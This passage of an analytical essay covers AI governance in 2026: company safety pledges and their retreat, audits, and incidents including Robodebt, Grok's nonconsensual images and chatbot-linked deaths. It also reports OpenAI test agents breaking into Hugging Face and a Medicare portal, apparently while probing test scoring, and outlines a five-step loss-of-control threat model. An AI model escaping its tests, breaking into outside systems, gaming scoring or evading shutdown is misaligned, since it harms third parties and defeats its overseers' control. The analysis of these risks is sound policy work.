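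Developers also answer to people with other priorities. In a survey in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first said doing so interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. These groups are small, but the answers suggest that a developer's own ethics matter less than the conditions the company sets.

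### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made the promises to the Biden White House that Bender and Hanna call toothless. The promises included testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and labeling AI-generated images and sound. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to check whether the companies had kept them. Two of the researchers scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

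The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but it can't exceed 21% because the other five companies each scored on at most two of the three questions. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

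A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and revealing how they guard their models could help thieves. Some of them hardly develop models. Other scores were generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling images and sound, partly because those whose models produce neither passed automatically. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

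Companies complied most visibly where the promise suited their business, which is roughly what one would expect if the race argument is right. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power or resources, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

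Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a promise had changed what a company does. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what the commitments required. They recommend that companies report what they did to carry out each promise, for instance six months after making it. Without such reports, nobody can separate the effect of a promise from what the company was already doing.

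### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses whether companies' precautions are good enough. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert could decide how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

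Four developers appear in both studies, with Google represented in the index by Google DeepMind:

| Company | White House promises met, end of 2024 | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | Index, existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | F |

The companies rank in almost the same order, but the index looks far worse for them. A company can meet a commitment to research safety by doing some research, but to do well on existential safety it must convince the experts that it has a credible plan for controlling systems more capable than people. The experts called the existing efforts "entirely inadequate".

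The letter grades exaggerate small differences because the institute rounds down. Anthropic's average was 2.66, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C because its average of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 cutoff.

The index faces more serious objections. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts, including Stuart Russell, share its fears. Two of the indicators also give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though a company with excellent safeguards could decline to do either. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, since those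 customers can add their own controls. Mistral's customers can do this, but they can also remove controls.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' responses to it. In early December, the Future of Life Institute still listed this edition on its home page.

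According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This finding doesn't depend on the grades, and anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied the company's precautions to its models' capabilities, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind those capabilities. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did, which made it unusually valuable because a rival or a regulator could rely on it without knowing who was ahead.

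Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on roadmaps for safety work and published risk reports. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with committing to outside audits and still gives its safety framework the highest grade of the nine.

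Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that the world could become less safe. The race model gives this argument some support, since in the model the only team taking full precautions nearly always loses.

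But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the original promise. Under the new condition, it would pause only with a comfortable lead, so the pledge no longer covers a close race, when it would matter most. In the race model, when everyone knows who is ahead, the risk of disaster is greatest if the leader's margin is small.

The experts behind the index accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves and asked Anthropic to restore its commitment. Russell similarly complained that the industry was retreating from its promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards. The Korean journalist 민 (2026) reports in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that some at the institute also worry that each retreat pressures other companies to lower their standards.

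Anthropic does keep some promises that cost it money. In the week the new policy took effect, it lost government business rather than drop its two restrictions on military use. But keeping those restrictions didn't require it to stop developing better models. A long pause might have left it behind its competitors, which is probably why the promise to pause was harder to keep.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

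Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has included a related clause that lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

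These conditions are stricter than they may appear. If two developers both follow the clause and one has slightly stronger safeguards, that developer can relax them a little but can't drop to its rival's level, so the two can't keep weakening each other's safeguards indefinitely. A third developer with no safeguards could still lead both to weaken theirs, because almost any safeguards they kept would be more protective than none.

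OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to stop letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards, and to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may be changed or removed.

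Recent offers to pause are even more conditional. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option to slow down or pause, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each company would need well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the three has said exactly what would trigger a pause or end it.

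If three companies each promise to stop once the other two have stopped, they all keep their word whether all three stop or none do, so the promises alone don't cause a pause. Such promises could make a pause possible if a government or another trusted outsider set a date and checked that everyone had complied.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies nevertheless restricted access to their models or paused work several times in 2026 without a legal order. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI took a two-week pause from some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that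 Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

In September OpenAI went further after another agent got past its internet restrictions. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models involving software tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

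These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI gave up a planned release while Anthropic and Google were putting out new models. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the companies had several reasons to act, most of which favored restraint.

Concern for safety would explain why the companies paused the kinds of testing and training that had gone wrong, but so would fear of legal liability. A developer whose agents have already attacked one company would struggle to argue that a second attack was unforeseeable, so carrying on would make a negligence case against it much easier to win. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, was investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

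The companies were also trying to influence future rules. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, and a developer that had shown restraint could expect lawmakers to take its views more seriously. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. Companies also had a commercial reason for restraint, even without a law, because few businesses would give an agent that exceeds its instructions access to their data.

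In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, but no publicly known pause followed. The pauses came after the July attack, which the victim had made public. This timing fits fear of publicity or lawsuits rather well, but it also fits sincere concern for safety, because the July attack was far more serious.

Better evidence could come from a few places:

- **Incidents that stayed secret.** If a company also paused after failures that no outsider knew about, publicity can't explain it. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could find out, and so could the states suing OpenAI if a court orders it to hand over internal documents.
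- **The reason a pause ends.** A company that cares about safety should resume when its models pass a test it named in advance. If it resumes because a rival has released something better, competition has won.
- **Developers with less to fear from courts.** If companies in countries with weak liability law find the same fault and carry on, the threat of lawsuits probably matters a great deal.

The most useful test of a voluntary promise would be a long pause that made a company fall behind its competitors. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. The pause may have been sincere, but it shows only that OpenAI will accept a short delay. By contrast, the pledge Anthropic dropped was supposed to hold for as long as the danger lasted.

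### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. AP reports that the accord is voluntary, relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and does not rule out later regulation. According to earlier press reports, it also calls for a board committee at each company to oversee the work. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and in October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

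The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by providing for an outside auditor. But an auditor needs access to the company's systems, a standard to judge them by and protection from being dismissed for an unwelcome finding. The arrangement resembles financial auditing, which works as well as it does partly because executives who falsify accounts can go to prison, but a company that ignored its AI auditor would break no law.

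Trump described the accord as "morally binding". A signatory that broke it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon suggests can be expensive. But that threat is unpredictable and depends on what the president cares about. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

A company that breaks the accord can be penalized indirectly, under consumer-protection law, if it tells customers it is complying. This gives a cautious company a reason to say as little as possible about its compliance.

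Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. She told AP that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, a voluntary audit that is adequate this year may not be next year, and the accord gives nobody the power to require a better one. Some proposals circulating in Congress would require continuous outside evaluation and incident reports.

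### Ten practices for rogue agents

On 16 October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents take significant actions without being told to. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin report that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A week earlier the White House had called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

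The practices apply to training and evaluation, which the EU AI Act may not cover and where the Hugging Face attack began. The agencies published them within months of the attack, an example of the speed that Thierer values in soft law.

Voluntary practices are weakest on reporting. A company whose agent escapes without outsiders noticing can avoid lawsuits, bad press and questions from Congress by keeping quiet. Suppose disclosing the escape would cost the company $50 million, while concealing it would cost $200 million if someone else revealed it, which has a 10% chance of happening. Silence then has an expected cost of $20 million, so a company that weighs only money keeps quiet. Voluntary practices don't change this calculation, because they carry no penalty.

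Voluntary practices could still matter in a negligence case. If an AI agent escaped from a company that had ignored them, a victim could cite them as evidence of what reasonable care required, much as American safety inspectors use voluntary industry standards for robots. The judge or jury wouldn't have to accept that argument, and the victim would first have to find out whose agent it was.

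## What harm AI has done so far, and whether a binding rule was missing

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separately uses software to collect incidents from news in several languages, and counted 435 in January 2026 alone.

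These totals don't show how much more dangerous AI has become, because the number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it goes wrong when they do, and how often somebody reports it. The count rose by 55% in 2025. If use grew by 30% and the share of incidents that get reported grew by 20%, the count would rise by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56) even if AI went wrong as often per use as before.

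Both probably grew. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* connects the higher counts to wider deployment. Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, so it also depends on the press, and its editors see more of what happens in English-speaking countries. In a survey of businesses outside China, however, the share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among the businesses that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. That rise could reflect heavier use by companies that already used AI a lot, but it could also reflect worse systems.

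The database can also count a fake shop website and a scheme that wrongs hundreds of thousands of people as one incident each, and it doesn't include harms that a rule prevented. To find out whether a missing rule was to blame, it's better to look closely at a few cases and ask what happened, which binding rule applied, whether anyone enforced it, and whether a better rule would plausibly have prevented the harm.

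### Robodebt

From July 2015 the Australian government used software to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, used income averaging. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly figures. The software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

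Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Their yearly income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software applied that average to every fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. The agency then sent a letter and left the person to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

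*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, puts the false debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. That is about A$2,000 each, a lot of money for someone on benefits but too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

The scheme broke existing law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a welfare appeals tribunal found in numerous cases that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. Several oversight bodies also looked into the scheme. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, so the agency could accept it and keep sending the same letter to everyone else.

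The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in November 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year (The New Daily, 2023). A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" (Mortgage Business).

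A body that could suspend the whole scheme once the tribunal had rejected its method would very probably have prevented most of the harm, as would a rule that an official must check a person's actual pay before demanding money. Another law against false debts would have added nothing. A law that covered only AI might have missed Robodebt, because the software did simple division. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, for example, says the Act should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

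### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs. Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

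Britain had several rules that applied. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime, even if the image was fake. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove such content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Parliament also made creating such images a crime in 2025, but the government didn't bring that offence into force until February 2026, after the scandal.

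Ofcom opened an investigation in January, within days of the first reports. In October, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. If it thinks X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional view and let X respond. Nine months after the images appeared, it had not reached that stage. The law also had a gap. Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate images people made with the separate Grok app, because of how the Act treats chatbots.

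X first warned users that they would face consequences if they prompted Grok for illegal content. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said outright that those people hadn't consented. By October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped people in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with the separate app. That is a real improvement, and it came without a fine, but many months late.

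A rule aimed at the company that makes the tool would probably have prevented most of this. The developer can refuse requests in one place before any image exists, while the police have to find thousands of often anonymous users one by one after the images are out. The EU's ban on AI that generates such images, which followed the Grok case, puts the duty on the developer. It won't stop a determined person who runs free software at home, but much of the harm in January came from people who only had to type a reply on a social network.

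### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and hadn't responded safely when he mentioned suicide.

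In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The ruling was legally important, but it established no facts about the death, because a judge has to assume at that point that the allegations are true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

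The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements about the conversations could be true. The eight states' consumer-protection suits against OpenAI include similar claims.

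Causation is hard to prove in these cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Some of them would have died even if the chatbot had made no difference, so a death after such a conversation doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed. But a small change in how a chatbot responds to that many people could affect many lives, for better or worse. Courts do have the unusual advantage of a written record of what the chatbot produced.

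Research makes it plausible that chatbots contribute to self-harm. A study described by Stanford HAI examined more than 35,000 conversation excerpts posted by users of Replika, a companion app, and identified six kinds of harm to which the chatbot could contribute, including self-inflicted harm. In a separate test of several models, behaviour that set limits was less common than behaviour that deepened the user's attachment, such as agreeing when the model shouldn't or isolating the user from other people. Neither study measured deaths.

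When Setzer died, only general rules on negligence and defective products applied. Rules for companion chatbots came later, in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. They require operators to have a procedure for suicidal users. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, after families sued. A duty to interrupt conversations about suicide and direct the user to help might have saved some of these people, but it isn't possible to say which. Such a procedure can fail in a long conversation, so a law would also need to require companies to test whether it works.

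### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test, and did little damage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. It thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own computers until 20 July, when it found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

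LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senator Josh Hawley then announced an investigation, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The European Commission's requests for information and California's lawsuit followed.

Few existing laws clearly applied to the attack. American computer-crime law mainly punishes people who break into a system on purpose, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. That leaves a negligence claim, which would be hard to prove, and the AI Act, which may not cover a model in testing. LaCasse also describes a new Californian law, SB 813, under which independent organisations will assess frontier models released on the market, so it too may not cover a model still in testing.

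A rule requiring developers to isolate their tests might have achieved little, since OpenAI had already tried to do that and presumably thought it had succeeded. A rule requiring them to watch the agents during a test, and stop any that left it, looks more useful. The attack went on for parts of three days. Someone watching might not have prevented the first break-in, but could plausibly have ended the attack within hours.

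According to Schwab and colleagues, other organisations reported similar incidents that month, including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents across ten test runs.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident came to light much more slowly. In June 2026 OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament:

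| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency in charge |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email, about a day and a half later |
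| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email, and Albanese then told the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI's models had also interacted with state services for crime, health and bushfire data, and that the company admitted it should have shared its findings sooner. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI executive Jason Kwon apologised to members of parliament in October.

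Albanese described the direct consequences as minor, which seems right, but the legal position is more troubling. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying anyone was up to them, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also claims that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question.

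On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a quick internal review but kept the findings secret. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. None of this is law yet, and the government intends to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. On compulsory reporting, the review recommended only that ministers "consider" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

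A reporting duty would have helped less than the anger over OpenAI's email suggests. The company was silent for 83 days, but for the first 54 it apparently didn't know about the June incident. Services Australia hadn't noticed it either. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from discovery, as New York's will, Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September. That would have closed the weakness in the portal almost four weeks sooner, but the agent had already left. It also wouldn't have warned anyone before the Hugging Face attack in July. For that, OpenAI would have needed to discover the June incident when it happened, which again points to a duty to monitor agents as they run.

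### Three failures behind "no rules"

The five cases look rather different once the answers are side by side.

| What happened | Binding rule at the time | Enforcement | Would a better rule have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt raised false debts against about 433,000 people | Welfare law, which the scheme broke | A court ruling after four years | Very probably, if a body could have suspended the scheme |
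| Grok sexualised photos of real people | In Britain, a ban on sharing such images and duties on platforms | An investigation with no provisional finding by October 2026 | Probably most of it, with a duty on the tool's maker |
| Families blame chatbots for deaths | Negligence and product liability | Lawsuits after the deaths, some of them settled | Possibly, but nobody can show it for a particular death |
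| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Negligence law, with the AI Act in dispute | Inquiries and lawsuits, no EU fine by early December | Plausibly, with live monitoring |
| OpenAI's agent entered a Medicare portal | No duty to notify, and no clear rule on the break-in | None | Not with a reporting duty alone, plausibly with live monitoring |

People who say AI has no rules may be complaining that no rule exists, that a rule exists but nobody enforces it, or that the authorities enforce it only after the harm is done.

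Australia had no rule requiring OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare incident, and a legislature can fix that by passing one. The claim that AI lacks binding rules fits this case well. It only partly fits the Hugging Face breach, because older law applied, though no rule clearly set out how a developer should supervise a dangerous test.

Robodebt is the clearest case of a rule that nobody enforced. The tribunal kept finding that the agency had no proof, and the agency carried on for years. The offender was also the government, which normally enforces the law. OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident to the European Commission is a much smaller example of the same problem. A new statute won't fix this problem if the same officials can ignore it. Enforcement takes inspectors, money and somebody with the power to halt violations.

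The Grok images and the chatbot deaths are mostly examples of enforcement after the harm. Some harms can be partly repaired at that point. A government can return A$2,000 to someone it wrongly billed, though it can't undo years of fear. But a woman can't remove every copy of a fake nude photograph of her that has spread across the internet, and a settlement can't bring back a child who has died. In such cases, the useful part of a rule is what it requires the company to do before release, such as testing the product on the kinds of requests that later led to harm.

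Under Australia's plan, compulsory reporting would fill a gap in the law, but it would start only when a company discovers an incident. The proposed crime of failing to prevent harm would also apply only after the damage, although fear of prosecution might make executives more careful beforehand. Independent checks of models could act earlier than either measure, provided the regulator gets to see a model while the company is still testing it, which is when the agents got out in both of OpenAI's incidents.

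## Whether the harm could reach the scale of humanity's future

None of the harm AI has done so far comes close to threatening humanity's future. Anyone who argues that future harm could do so has to explain how AI would kill nearly everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to recover. Even the collapse of civilisation might not have either result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world, some depend less on infrastructure than others, and some might adapt after today's institutions were gone.

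Writers on the subject mostly describe four ways AI could cause harm on this scale. AI systems could escape human control, help someone build a weapon that kills enormous numbers of people, let a small group seize power permanently, or gradually take over so much work that people lose their influence over society.

### Systems that nobody can stop

The usual account of loss of control has five steps:

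1. Developers train a system that pursues something other than what they intended.
2. The system behaves well in tests, so nobody notices.
3. It gets onto computers that its developer doesn't control.
4. It gains money, computing power or human helpers, until people can no longer shut it down.
5. It uses that position in a way that kills people or keeps them out of power permanently.

An AI system could harm people without hating them if they stood in the way of its goal. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that such a system could cause chaos just by talking to people and could design biological and computer viruses, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

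The broadest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its more than 100 contributors included Hinton and Russell on one side of the argument and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also found that models were recognising tests, and exploiting loopholes in them, more often. That makes the second step more plausible, because a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release.

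The review covers only evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took the third step by breaking into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was still able to contain them.

Steps four and five have the least evidence. An escaped system would need electricity, working data centres and spare parts, all of which people supply. If it killed its suppliers before it had robots to replace them, it would soon stop running. People who fear this route answer that a very capable system would avoid this by waiting until it had the robots. That wait might be short if people keep handing work over to AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs an AI-risk non-profit, says people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI and give it more power as it automates more of the economy.

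Experiments on today's models cannot settle what a far more capable model would do, so researchers who know the same facts disagree widely. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Weapons that kill on an enormous scale

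The weapons route needs a person or group that wants mass death. AI would help them choose, make and release a pathogen, and the disease would then have to spread faster than doctors and governments could respond.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The tests didn't show that the models would do so, however, and a novice with good instructions would still have to do the laboratory work, such as growing a virus.

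Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous one. About half of the participants could only search the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the procedures or told them which materials to pick.

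The main outcome was whether someone completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it, so AI had no significant effect. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers later combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

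This trial is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn most novices into virologists in 2025, but much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. So few people finished that the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, a weakness that newer models may not share. The trial tested mid-2025 models, and the UK AI Security Institute has since found large improvements in the protocols that AI writes. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the institute's feasibility score for AI-generated bacteriology protocols reached almost nine out of ten by 2026. But the trial shows that people can have instructions and still fail in the lab. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might benefit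 more from advice on design.

A successful attack would probably still fall far short of extinction. In an earlier study, 46 biosecurity and biology experts estimated how certain advances in AI would affect the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. But a disease that killed 100,000 people, or even 100 million, would leave most of humanity alive. To threaten humanity's future, a disease would have to reach remote populations and kill nearly everyone it reached, or set off something worse, such as a nuclear war.

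Rules for AI developers are only one way to block this route. A law could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, which would help even against an attacker who never used AI.

### A small group that keeps power

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to run the state and workers to pay for it, and these people can refuse. AI could remove that check by doing much of their work. A president, a general or the head of an AI company who controlled such systems could use them to watch opponents, break into rivals' computers and run armed drones, and could cancel elections without worrying about a mutiny.

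A group that used AI to seize power could endanger humanity's future only if it had a large lead over everyone else and kept power permanently. Several companies now sell highly capable models, so a group using one would face opponents using the others. Foreign governments with nuclear weapons would also resist conquest. Past dictatorships have ended through revolts, lost wars and quarrels over succession. AI police might prevent a revolt, but they wouldn't necessarily settle a quarrel among the people who command them.

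There is little direct evidence on whether AI could cause harm on this scale by concentrating power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. NDTV Profit reports that they saw an 18% chance of AI concentrating power with catastrophic results by 2030. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, "catastrophic" included civilisation-scale damage to democracy, from which countries might recover. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may press a company to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it isn't evidence that anyone is planning to seize power.

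New rules could make this route harder or easier. A law requiring companies to have outside evaluators on site might expose a secret plan, but one that let officials commandeer the best models would be very useful to a would-be dictator.

### A slow loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a disaster that involves no rogue system, attack or coup. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend.

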